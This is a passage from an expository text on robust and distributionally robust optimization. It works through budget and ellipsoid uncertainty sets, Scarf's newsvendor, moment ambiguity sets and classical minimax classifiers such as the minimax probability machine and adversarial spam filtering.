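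Interest revived around 1997, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, turned to ellipsoids. Independent random errors are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The ellipsoid's protection term behaves like a standard deviation, so it grows more slowly than the box's as the number of coefficients rises. For 100 terms with dⱼ = 1, the box adds 100, but an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 adds only 30. The square root in the ellipsoid's term makes the constraint curved, so the problem becomes a *second-order cone program*, which is harder to solve than a linear program, though solvers can handle large ones.

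In *The Price of Robustness* (preprint 2001, journal publication 2004), Bertsimas and Sim give a formulation that is less conservative than the box but still a linear program. They limit how many coefficients can take their worst values at once. Setting this limit, the budget Γ, to zero ignores the errors, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the box. A planner can choose a value in between by using a bound on the probability that a constraint is violated.

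Suppose the bakery plans 20 batches of bread, 15 of cakes and 20 of pies, which should take 80 hours. The estimated times could be wrong by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 hours per batch, so the dⱼ are 2, 3 and 6 hours.

| Set | Protection (hours) | Total (hours) | Within 88 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 6 | 86 | Yes |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 | 87 | Yes |
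| Budget, Γ = 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 89 | No |
| Box | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 | 91 | No |

With Γ = 1, the worst case is that pies take 1.8 hours a batch and the other estimates are right. At the worst point of the ellipsoid, all three estimates are too low, by 2/7, 3/7 and 6/7 of their listed errors. The bakery can meet the limit for Γ = 2 by dropping one batch of pies, but it must drop two for the box.

The shape of the uncertainty set made a larger difference in an antenna design from *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002). The antenna combines 40 rings, and the designer chooses their weights to keep the response close to 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible elsewhere. With exact weights, the ordinary optimum had an unwanted response of 0.018. But when the weights varied at random by up to 0.1%, as they might in a real device, this response rose to between 97 and 536. With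 the same errors, a design based on an ellipsoid stayed below 0.066, and one based on a box stayed at about 0.110. Both still performed well with errors of 2%. The ellipsoid design's 0.065 is 3.6 times the ordinary optimum, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

### How duality removes the inner maximum

A linear programming solver needs a list of linear constraints, but the budget's protection term contains a maximum. Writing a separate constraint for each choice of Γ coefficients would require about 17 trillion constraints when Γ is 10 and there are 100 coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim's proof instead uses *duality*, which pairs a linear maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value.

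For a fixed plan x, the protection term is

max over z of Σ dⱼzⱼ, subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

(The zⱼ can be positive here because dⱼ already uses the absolute value of xⱼ.) Now take any numbers λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0 such that λ + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every j. For every allowed z,

Σ dⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ = λ Σ zⱼ + Σ pⱼzⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σ pⱼ.

So any such λ and p give an upper bound on the protection term. To see that the best bound is exact, let λ be the Γ-th largest dⱼ, and let pⱼ be the amount by which dⱼ exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. The bound is then the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ. For the bakery with Γ = 2, λ is 3 and the pⱼ are 0, 0 and 3, so the bound is 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, as in the table.

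The original constraint had to hold *for every* z. It is now enough that *some* λ and p make the bound small enough, and the solver can search for these at the same time as x. The constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b,
λ + pⱼ ≥ âⱼyⱼ and −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ for every j,
λ, pⱼ, yⱼ ≥ 0,

where yⱼ stands in for |xⱼ|. Every line is linear, and the number of lines grows only in proportion to the number of uncertain coefficients.

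*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) shows that the same step works for any uncertainty set described by linear inequalities. The step also applies to DRO, because an expected loss is linear in the probabilities.

The step can fail when the constraint is not linear in the uncertain data. For quadratic constraints, even a box-shaped uncertainty set can make the exact robust counterpart NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a safe approximation. It may reject a robust decision, but only one that would fail if the errors were π/2 (about 1.57) times as large.

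### Robust least squares

Uncertain data also affect regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of measured features. Here each row of A holds the features of one training example, b holds the outcomes and x holds the weights. Ordinary least squares minimizes ‖b − Ax‖, the length of the vector of prediction errors. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) instead minimized the largest value this length can take when the data are wrong by a bounded amount.

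Suppose the errors form a matrix Δ whose squared entries sum to at most ρ². With r = b − Ax, the triangle inequality gives

‖b − (A + Δ)x‖ = ‖r − Δx‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ρ‖x‖.

An opponent can reach this bound by choosing Δ = −ρ r xᵀ/(‖r‖‖x‖), which makes −Δx point in the same direction as r and gives it length ρ‖x‖. (If r or x is zero, the bound is just as easy to reach.) Hence

max over Δ of ‖b − (A + Δ)x‖ = ‖b − Ax‖ + ρ‖x‖.

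Robust least squares is therefore ordinary least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. El Ghaoui and Lebret also let the outcomes b be uncertain, which changes the penalty to ρ√(‖x‖² + 1). Statisticians had long used similar penalties, under the name *regularization*, to stop models from fitting noise.

Large weights are dangerous because they magnify errors in the data. Suppose two thermometers in the same room agree exactly. Weights of ½ and ½ then give the right temperature, and so do weights of 50 and −49. But with ρ = 0.1, errors in the readings can add 0.07 to the length of the error vector with the first pair of weights and 7 with the second.

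The penalty depends on the uncertainty set. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) limited the error in each feature separately, so that the i-th column of Δ has length at most cᵢ. By the same argument, the penalty becomes Σ cᵢ|xᵢ|. If all the cᵢ are equal, this is the *lasso*, a popular method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The robust version suggests that this happens because a feature gets a non-zero weight only if it remains useful under every allowed error. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers, also have a robust interpretation.

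*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes this as giving the lasso penalty a concrete meaning, as protection against noise in the data. That is fair if someone has measured the noise and set the cᵢ accordingly. More often, analysts choose the penalty by testing which value predicts best, and the uncertainty set is whichever one matches that penalty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) acknowledges that the lasso penalty could be seen as an artifact of the chosen set, and responds by deriving the set from a direct count of the non-zero weights. Robustness in this sense also does not imply other kinds. Xu and colleagues prove that no method that favours sparse solutions can be *stable*, where stable means that changing one training example hardly changes the result.

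### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A planner who prepares for the worst may give up a lot to guard against data that never occur. The main alternative is a *chance constraint*, which has to hold only with a stated probability, such as 99%. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that this looks less conservative, but only if the data are random, the planner knows their distribution and a probabilistic guarantee is good enough. The coefficients of PILOT4 are fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly, so it is unclear what their distribution would mean. A probabilistic guarantee may also not be enough for a pension saver, who saves for retirement only once and can't rely on good and bad luck averaging out, as someone who plays the lottery every week might.

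They also defend caution, pointing out that bridge designers routinely make parts 30–50% thicker than their calculations require. That margin is reasonable for bridges, but the example doesn't help much with choosing the size of the uncertainty set, since someone still has to decide on 30% rather than 300%.

Problems with chance constraints can also be slow to solve. Bertsimas and colleagues divided money among ten assets using 300 months of past returns. Minimizing the exact probability of a loss for eight target returns took 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust problems took under ten minutes. On the original data, the exact portfolios lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2–3% compared with those from the ellipsoid. Portfolios from the budget set did worse. But after a random change of up to 2% in every return, one of the robust methods always beat the exact one, and the budget portfolios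 barely changed. The comparison used a single random trial, although Bertsimas and colleagues describe the result as typical.

Part of the cost of robustness comes from having to decide first, as it did for the organiser of the fête. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which x₁ and x₂ are non-negative and sum to 1, with two further constraints:

a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1.

The planner knows only that a₁ and a₂ lie between ½ and 1½ and sum to 2. Someone who sees their values before deciding can always satisfy both constraints by setting x₁ = 1 if a₁ is at least 1 and x₂ = 1 otherwise. But the robust counterpart requires a single decision that works for all possible values, and it has no solution because a₁ = ½ requires x₁ = 0 and a₂ = ½ requires x₂ = 0.

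They prove that this gap disappears if the data in different constraints vary independently and the possible decisions are bounded. The robust optimum is then no worse than the optimum for the worst single set of data, so seeing the data before deciding would not improve the worst-case guarantee.

### Robust solutions as distributionally robust ones

Each solution to a robust optimization problem also solves a DRO problem, even though robust optimization doesn't seem to use distributions. For a single uncertain quantity, this follows from the earlier result that the worst expected loss over all distributions on a region equals the largest loss in it. In *A Distributional Interpretation of Robust Optimization*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove a general version that covers problems with several uncertain quantities of the same kind, such as a sample of n data points, each with its own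 uncertainty set Zᵢ.

Suppose a robust planner minimizes the average of the n worst losses. This average can be written as

(1/n) Σ max over z ∈ Zᵢ of ℓ(x, z) = sup over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)],

where 𝒫 contains every distribution that spreads a probability of 1/n over each Zᵢ. The two sides are equal because the earlier result applies to each Zᵢ separately.

The commuter's five journeys took 20, 20, 25, 25 and 35 minutes. Suppose each could have been up to 5 minutes shorter or longer. If the commuter leaves 25 minutes ahead, the worst distribution has journeys of 15, 15, 30, 30 and 40 minutes, with an average loss of 14. The robust choice is to leave 26 minutes and 40 seconds ahead, which lowers the largest expected loss over the distributions in 𝒫 to 12.7. But the theorem doesn't imply that the true distribution belongs to 𝒫. If roadworks add 15 minutes to each of the original journeys,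 the true distribution lies outside 𝒫, and the average loss from the robust choice is 26.7.

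## Ambiguity sets defined by moments

A robust plan has to work for every value in the uncertainty set, however improbable. But planners often know something about the probabilities. A shop may know roughly what its average daily sales are and how much they vary, without knowing the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call averages of this kind *moments*. The first moment of Z is the average of Z, the second is the average of Z², and so on. A moment ambiguity set contains every distribution whose moments match stated values or fall within stated limits.

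### Scarf's newsvendor

Herbert Scarf's inventory problem of 1958 is the classic example. A newsvendor buys q newspapers at cost c each before knowing the demand D, sells them at price p while demand lasts, and throws the rest away. The newsvendor knows only that D is nonnegative and has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose μ = 100, σ = 20, p = 4 and c = 1.

If the newsvendor knows the demand distribution, he should keep adding newspapers until the chance of selling the last one falls to c/p, which is 25% here. For normally distributed demand, that means ordering about 113.5 newspapers.

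Without the distribution, the newsvendor has to find the worst one. Sales equal demand minus the shortage (D − q)⁺, which is the number of customers who leave without a newspaper, so the expected profit is

pμ − pE[(D − q)⁺] − cq.

Only the middle term depends on the shape of the distribution. The shortage equals half of |D − q| + (D − q), and the average of |D − q| can't exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)². That square root is s = √(σ² + (q − μ)²), so

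E[(D − q)⁺] ≤ ½(s − (q − μ)).

The two sides are equal only if |D − q| always has the same value. The worst distribution therefore has just two points, q − s and q + s, and the mean fixes the probability of the higher one at ½(1 − (q − μ)/s). (This requires q − s to be at least zero, which here means an order of at least 52. For smaller orders, the worst case is a demand of either 0 or 104.)

Putting the bound into the profit and setting the derivative to zero gives (q − μ)/s = 1 − 2c/p, and hence Scarf's rule:

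q = μ + (σ/2)(√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))).

The newsvendor should order about 111.5 newspapers. Then s is 23.1, and in the worst case demand is 88.5 with probability 0.75 and 134.6 with probability 0.25. The expected shortage is 5.8 newspapers, so the expected profit is at least about 265. *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* (Du, Han and Zuluaga, 2012) splits this profit into two terms, here 300 − 34.6. The first is the profit if demand were always 100, and Scarf interpreted the second as a loss due to incomplete information. If the second term exceeds the first, which happens when σ/μ is greater than √((p − c)/c), the newsvendor should order nothing.

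The order and the two-point distribution form a saddle point. Under that distribution, each newspaper beyond the first 88.5 sells with probability 25%, so on average it earns back exactly its cost, and every order from 88.5 to 134.6 has the same expected profit. But Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues explain in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information* (2013) that a different order would face a different worst case. For an order of 120, the worst case is a demand of either 91.7 or 148.3, and the guaranteed expected profit falls to 263.4.

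If demand in this example really is normal, ordering the robust quantity of 111.5 instead of 113.5 lowers the expected profit by only 0.12, from about 274.6.

### Moment problems and their duals

The bound on the shortage also follows from duality, which works for many other moment sets. The worst distribution solves a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of every possible demand. This program has infinitely many unknowns but only three constraints, which require the probabilities to sum to one and the mean and second moment to equal their specified values. The dual problem has three unknowns, the coefficients of a parabola that must lie on or above the shortage at every demand w.

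Any such parabola gives an upper bound, because its average height is at least the expected shortage and depends only on the mean and variance. The parabola with the lowest average is

(w − q + s)²/(4s).

It touches the graph of the shortage at w = q − s and w = q + s, and its average height is ½(s − (q − μ)), the same bound as before. A distribution can reach the bound only if all its probability lies at those two values of w, which is why the worst-case distribution has two points.

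The Czech mathematician Jitka Žáčková, who later published as Jitka Dupačová, studied minimax versions of linear programs with random data in 1966. Delage and Ye (2009), in *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit her 1987 work with a method for the case in which the planner knows only the mean and the range. For example, a newsvendor who knows only that demand averages 100 and lies between 0 and 200 has to plan for a demand of 0 or 200 with equal probability. The robust order is then 200, with a guaranteed profit of 200, so knowing the standard deviation as well raises the guaranteed profit by 65.

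With more moments, a polynomial of higher degree replaces the parabola. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, note that the formulas for three and four moments already involve the roots of cubic and quartic equations. Bertsimas and Ioana Popescu, and also Jean Lasserre, instead computed such bounds by *semidefinite programming*. A semidefinite program is like a linear program but can also require a matrix M of unknowns to be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that yᵀMy is nonnegative for every vector y. We can use this kind of constraint to require that a polynomial never fall below a given line. For example, A + Bw + Cw² is nonnegative for every w exactly when the matrix with rows (A, B/2) and (B/2, C) is positive semidefinite.

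The problem is harder when several quantities are uncertain. Delage and Ye list it as intractable when all moments up to the fourth or higher are fixed, or when the range, mean and covariance matrix are fixed exactly. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each quantity and a measure of how each pair varies together. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by requiring a polynomial to be a sum of squares, which guarantees that it is never negative but rules out some valid polynomials. Yang, Yang and Zhong (2026) use a sequence of such approximations to choose portfolios when stock returns are polynomial functions of other factors, and give conditions for checking that a solution is truly optimal.

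### The Delage–Ye set

Scarf's rule treats the mean and standard deviation as exact. In an example from Andersson and colleagues, ten observed demands have a mean of 75.4 and a standard deviation of 44.1, while the distribution that produced them has a mean of 66.7 and a standard deviation of 47.1. Delage and Ye's *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (2010) allows for errors in both.

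Let μ̂ and Σ̂ be the mean and covariance matrix of the sample. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution P that meets three conditions:

P(Z ∈ S) = 1,
(E_P[Z] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_P[Z] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁,
E_P[(Z − μ̂)(Z − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ (1 + γ₂)Σ̂.

The first condition keeps Z within a region S of possible values. The second puts the true mean inside an ellipsoid that is centered on the sample mean and is wider in directions where the data vary more. In the third, A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. For an investor, the third condition means that no portfolio's average squared deviation from its estimated return is more than 1 + γ₂ times its estimated variance. None of the conditions sets a lower limit on the variance.

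For the newsvendor, suppose γ₁ is 0.01 and γ₂ is 0.1. The mean can then range from 98 to 102, and the average squared deviation from 100 can be at most 440 instead of 400. The worst case has a mean of 98. The robust order falls to 110.1, and the guarantee drops from 265.4 to 257.8.

Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states how the two parameters depend on the data. Given M independent observations, and possible values that all lie within a distance R of the origin, the set contains the true distribution with probability greater than 1 − δ for some γ₁ of order R² log(1/δ)/M and some γ₂ of order R²√(log(1/δ)/M). Four times as much data therefore cuts γ₁ to a quarter and γ₂ to a half. (Since γ₁ limits the squared error in the mean, the permitted error itself also halves.)

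The resulting problem is a semidefinite program for the same reason as before. Suppose an investor puts amounts x into stocks with returns Z and has a utility function made of straight pieces, u(y) = min over k of (aₖy + bₖ). The dual problem looks for a quadratic function r − vᵀz − zᵀQz that never exceeds the utility u(xᵀz), so that its average gives a lower bound on expected utility. This requires

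aₖxᵀz + bₖ + vᵀz + zᵀQz − r ≥ 0 for every z in S and every k.

If S is the whole space, each k requires one matrix to be positive semidefinite. Its top row has blocks Q and (v + aₖx)/2, and its bottom row has blocks (v + aₖx)ᵀ/2 and bₖ − r. The solver can search for x, r, v and Q at the same time. Because the third condition sets only an upper limit on the spread, Q must also be positive semidefinite. The left-hand side is therefore convex in z, and its minimum is easy to find even when S is a bounded region. If the covariance were fixed exactly, the left-hand side could curve downwards in some directions, and finding its minimum would be hard in general.

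### A test on stock prices

Delage tested the method on the prices of 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007. In 300 experiments, one investor maximized the worst expected utility over the Delage–Ye set, and another maximized expected utility under a single estimated distribution. Delage compared their wealth from 2001 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2007. The robust investor did better 79% of the time, with an average improvement of 67%.

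That is a large difference, but the 300 experiments drew on the same 30 stocks and the same years, so they are far from independent. The other investor also had no protection against estimation error. The result is good evidence against treating an estimated distribution as exact, but weaker evidence that this particular set is better than other ways of being cautious.

### Same moments, different distributions

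More data shrink γ₁ and γ₂ to zero, but the set does not shrink to the true distribution. It still contains every distribution on S with the true mean and a covariance no larger than the true one. If demand is normal, a newsvendor with unlimited data could expect a profit of 274.6, but Scarf's guarantee stays at 265.4. In *Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution*, Delage (2011) listed as an open question whether tractable models of this kind could be made consistent, so that they reach the right answer as data accumulate. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics*, Fang et al. (2026) credit moment sets with computational advantages but call their statistical shortcomings "irreconcilable".

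Andersson and colleagues give two demand distributions, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. One is normal, and the other is an equal mixture of two narrow normal distributions centred near 77 and 123. Demand falls between 90 and 110 about 31% of the time under the normal distribution and 10% under the mixture. At a price of 4 and a cost of 1, the best order is 116.9 for the normal distribution and 122.9 for the mixture, while Scarf's rule gives 114.4 for both. Using Scarf's rule reduces profit only slightly, by about 0.15 for the normal distribution and 2.7 (1%) for the mixture.

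A second complaint is that the worst case is unrealistic, since no shop faces demand that is always either 88.5 or 134.6. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who worry that the newsvendor prepares for an overly conservative scenario and does badly in more likely ones. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, also call Scarf's solution "quite pessimistic" and prefer a version of minimax regret.

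The worst-case distribution can even put all its probability on a single point. Delage considers an airline that buys planes years in advance but can later rent, lease out and reassign them as prices and costs become known. This flexibility makes variation profitable, so if the set places only an upper limit on the spread, the worst distribution in it has no variation at all. The robust plan therefore treats the average values as certain or, if the mean is uncertain, plans for the worst possible mean. In three test cases, this plan came within 0.02% of the profit from a full probabilistic model and took at most 30 seconds to compute, while the full model took up to six hours. Under the least favourable distribution in the set, though, the gap could be as large as 8%.

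### Judging the decision instead of the worst case

Das and colleagues reply that the newsvendor uses the order quantity, not the worst-case distribution, so a strange worst case does no harm if it leads to a sensible order. Delage and Ye's 2009 experiment strongly supports this distinction. They chose portfolios using only some moments of a distribution they knew exactly, and compared the results with the true optimum.

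| Moments used | Average error in the estimated objective | Average loss from the decision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 2nd | −3000% | 0.06% | 0.6 seconds |
| Up to the 4th | −6% | 0.006% | 3.3 seconds |
| Up to the 6th | −4% | 0.006% | 24 seconds |

With two moments, the worst-case value was useless as a forecast, but the portfolio was almost as good as the best possible one.

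The reply fails when the order itself is poor. For each of several profit margins, Andersson and colleagues sampled 100,000 demand distributions, each with random probabilities on ten possible demands between 0 and 300. They compared Scarf's rule with a *maximum entropy* rule, which uses the distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond the known mean and variance (close to a normal one when σ/μ is small). With a margin of 80% of the price, Scarf's rule fell short of the attainable profit by 1.7% on average, compared with 0.7% for maximum entropy. With a margin of 20%, the average shortfalls were 41.6% for Scarf's rule and 8.3% for maximum entropy.

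Most of the profit lost at low margins is probably lost by ordering nothing. When the margin is 20%, Scarf's rule is to order nothing if the standard deviation is more than half the mean. In the samples that met this condition, the rule lost all the available profit, which averaged 5.54. Andersson and colleagues compare this with a retailer who stays out of California for fear of an earthquake. They admit that the results depend on how one samples the distributions, and that their procedure almost never produced one close to Scarf's worst cases. Someone who accepts their sampling as a fair description of the possibilities is already close to doing a Bayesian analysis and has less need for a worst-case one.

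### Heavy-tailed demand

Das and colleagues also show that Scarf's order is exactly right for a single, smooth-tailed distribution. Suppose the expected shortage equalled Scarf's bound for every order q. Differentiating the bound gives the distribution for which this is true:

F(w) = ½(1 + (w − μ)/√(σ² + (w − μ)²)).

At w = 111.5 this is 0.75, so the chance of selling the last newspaper is 25%, as it should be. F is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. Demand can't be negative, so the newsvendor's version replaces all values below 52 with zero, which then has a probability of 3.8%. The same distribution justifies Scarf's order at every price and cost for which his rule gives an order above zero.

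The existence of such a distribution is unsurprising, because Alexander Shapiro and Anton Kleywegt had shown that a single distribution can replace any ambiguity set in this problem, provided the largest possible mean is finite. Its plausibility matters more. It has infinite variance, so it is not in Scarf's set, and a newsvendor who knows that σ is 20 orders as if the variance were infinite. The chance that demand exceeds 200 is about 1% under this distribution and about 3 in 10 million under the normal one. For a newspaper, which might sell twice as many copies after a major event, 1% may be the better guess.

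The difference matters most when the newsvendor can't afford to run out.

| Cost as a share of price | Order under normal demand | Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 113.5 | 111.5 |
| 5% | 132.9 | 141.3 |
| 1% | 146.5 | 198.5 |
| 0.1% | 161.8 | 415.8 |

Whether an order of 416 is sensible depends on the tail of the demand distribution. Das and colleagues simulated exponential and lognormal demand with a small amount of heavy-tailed contamination, much as Huber had contaminated the normal distribution. When the cost of running out was high, the robust order did better than the order optimal for the uncontaminated distribution. They also extended the result to newsvendors who know the mean and the average of D^α, for any α above 1. At high margins, the robust order in this setting is optimal for a demand whose tail falls off roughly like w^(−α), so choosing which moment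 to fix also determines how heavy a tail the newsvendor prepares for.

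## Minimax classifiers before deep learning

A *classifier* is a rule that assigns each input to a category, such as spam or legitimate email. From the 1960s to the 2010s, statisticians and computer scientists designed classifiers to withstand different opponents. Some could choose the distribution of inputs in each category, while others could edit individual inputs or change how common each category was.

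### A likelihood ratio with limits

The simplest case is a test between two known distributions. Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if a machine is healthy or 2 if it is faulty. The *likelihood ratio* of a reading x is its density p₁(x) for a faulty machine divided by its density p₀(x) for a healthy one, which here is e^(2x − 2). The standard test multiplies the ratios of all the readings and reports a fault if the product is large enough.

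One bad reading can cancel the evidence from many good ones in this test. Nine readings of 0 give a product of e⁻¹⁸, which is overwhelming evidence that the machine is healthy. But a tenth reading of 10 has a ratio of e¹⁸, which brings the product back to 1. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, therefore replaced any ratio below a limit c′ with c′, and any ratio above a limit c″ with c″.

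He proved that this test is minimax when a fraction ε of the readings can come from any distribution at all, whether the machine is healthy or faulty. The opponent does most harm by placing the bad readings where they already point to the wrong answer. The least favourable densities are

q₀ = (1 − ε)p₀ where p₁/p₀ < c″, and (1 − ε)p₁/c″ elsewhere,
q₁ = (1 − ε)p₁ where p₁/p₀ > c′, and (1 − ε)c′p₀ elsewhere.

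The ratio q₁/q₀ equals the original ratio where that lies between the limits c′ and c″, c′ where it is lower, and c″ where it is higher. The robust test is therefore the standard test for q₀ against q₁, just as Huber's estimator was the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀. Requiring each density to have a total probability of 1 determines the limits. For ε = 0.05 they are about 0.15 and 6.6, and the ten readings then favour a healthy machine by about 3.8 million to one.

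In *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (1973), Huber and Strassen found that minimax tests reduce to a standard test between one fixed pair of distributions for a wide class of ambiguity sets, including all those in common use at the time. According to *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007), Huber derived the limits on the likelihood ratio for two more specific cases, contamination and sets that bound the gap between cumulative distributions.

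### Known means and covariances

Huber's test requires the densities p₀ and p₁, which nobody knows for emails or medical records with dozens of features. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) uses only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The opponent can choose any pair of distributions with those moments, as in Scarf's inventory problem.

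A linear classifier computes a score aᵀz for each input z and compares it with a cut-off b. Suppose the cut-off is κ standard deviations from a class's mean score. Let U be the distance of a score from that mean in the direction of the cut-off, also in standard deviations. Then U has mean 0 and variance 1, and an error requires U ≥ κ. Whenever that happens, (U + 1/κ)² is at least (κ + 1/κ)², so

P(U ≥ κ) ≤ E[(U + 1/κ)²] / (κ + 1/κ)² = (1 + 1/κ²) / (κ + 1/κ)² = 1/(1 + κ²).

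The opponent can reach this bound by setting U to κ with probability 1/(1 + κ²) and to −1/κ otherwise. The worst-case accuracy is therefore κ²/(1 + κ²). A cut-off two standard deviations from the mean (κ = 2) guarantees 80% accuracy, compared with 97.7% if the data were normally distributed.

The *minimax probability machine* chooses a and b to make κ as large as possible for both classes at once. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, this means maximizing

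κ = aᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂) / (√(aᵀΣ₁a) + √(aᵀΣ₂a)),

which is a second-order cone program. For example, if spam contains 7 exclamation marks on average with a standard deviation of 2, and legitimate email contains 1 with a standard deviation of 1, then κ is 6/3 = 2 and the cut-off is 3.

A larger κ also means higher accuracy under normal distributions. Someone who assumes normality and maximizes accuracy on the worse class will therefore choose the same a and b, but will predict a different accuracy than someone who assumes the worst distribution.

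Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the guarantee with accuracy on test data in a shorter paper, *Minimax Probability Machine*. They also used a Gaussian kernel, which lets a linear method produce curved boundaries.

| Data set | Guaranteed, linear | Measured, linear | Guaranteed, kernel | Measured, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 83.6% | 97.2% |
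| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 33.0% | 74.6% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

Every guarantee held, but some were of little use. The one for the diabetes data was no better than the 50% that tossing a coin would guarantee. The guarantees also assume that the estimated means and covariances are exact, although the 2002 paper includes a correction for errors in them.

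### Opponents who edit the input

A spammer can change the wording of an email but cannot choose the distribution of all spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which the spammer is penalized for making changes. The filter starts as *naive Bayes*, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email and adds up the scores. In one version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added to it. The spammer's best strategy is to add the fewest words that bring the total below the filter's threshold, or to leave the email alone if that would lose more points than it gains.

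The improved filter works backwards from this strategy. It calculates the probability that a spammer would send an email x′ as

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original email x for which A(x) = x′.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the original spam messages and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164.

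The improved filter also flagged no legitimate messages in the test with added words, compared with two for naive Bayes. It treats an undisguised email that looks like spam as legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. A spammer who sends the original text could therefore get through. The filter is the best reply to one predicted strategy, and unlike a minimax rule it offers no guarantee against others.

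Dalvi and colleagues judged that finding an equilibrium was computationally intractable in general. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs. When they let the two sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round became associated with spam, so the spammer dropped them in the next, and they then lost that association.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) used a minimax rule in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their opponent can set as many as K features of each input to zero, as when pixels in a camera fail or words disappear from spam. The classifier gives feature xⱼ a weight wⱼ, and the label y is +1 or −1. The *margin* of an example is y Σ wⱼxⱼ, which is positive if the classifier is right. The *hinge loss* is max(0, 1 − margin), so even a correct answer has a loss if its margin is below 1.

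Deleting feature j removes ywⱼxⱼ from the margin, so the worst deletion removes the K largest of these contributions. Suppose one classifier has contributions of 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has three contributions of 1. Both have a margin of 3. After the worst single deletion, the first has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5, while the second has a margin of 2 and no loss. Training against the worst deletion therefore discourages reliance on any one feature.

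The sum of the K largest contributions has the same form as the protection term in Bertsimas and Sim's budget set, so the same duality argument replaces it with linear constraints, and training becomes a quadratic program. The problem is much harder if the opponent must delete the same K features from every example. The best deletion then depends on all the hinge losses at once, and Globerson and Roweis knew of no efficient way to find it.

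The two researchers trained the classifier to separate twelve pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, using 50 examples of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. The error rate rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that also uses the hinge loss. On one public collection of spam, the robust classifier did better even with no words deleted. On a second collection, from one researcher's personal mailbox, it did better with up to about 20 words deleted. Beyond that, neither method did better than always guessing the more common class.

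The comparison somewhat favours the robust method, because Globerson and Roweis chose K using validation data with the same number of deletions as the test data. The best K was well below the number of deleted pixels. For example, it was about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing. Random deletions do less harm than worst-case ones, so setting K to the full number of deletions would have been too cautious.

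### The opponent hidden in the support vector machine

The support vector machine minimizes the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to protection against an opponent who can move the training inputs. If δᵢ is the movement of example i, then

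max over δ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) = c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the opponent's movements must satisfy Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

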